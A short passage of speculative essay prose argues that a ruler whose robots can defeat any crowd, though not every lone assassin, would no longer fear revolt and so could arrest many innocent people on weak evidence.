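Assassins and saboteurs could be an exception, because one person acting alone may succeed and almost anyone might be that person. Today a ruler who arrests 10,000 innocent people to catch 99 dangerous ones risks a revolt. If robots could defeat any crowd but could not stop every assassin, he would still fear the 99 without having to worry about angering the 10,000. He would then have reason to arrest people on very weak evidence, unless he cared what happened to innocent people or his AI could tell them apart from the dangerous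 ones.
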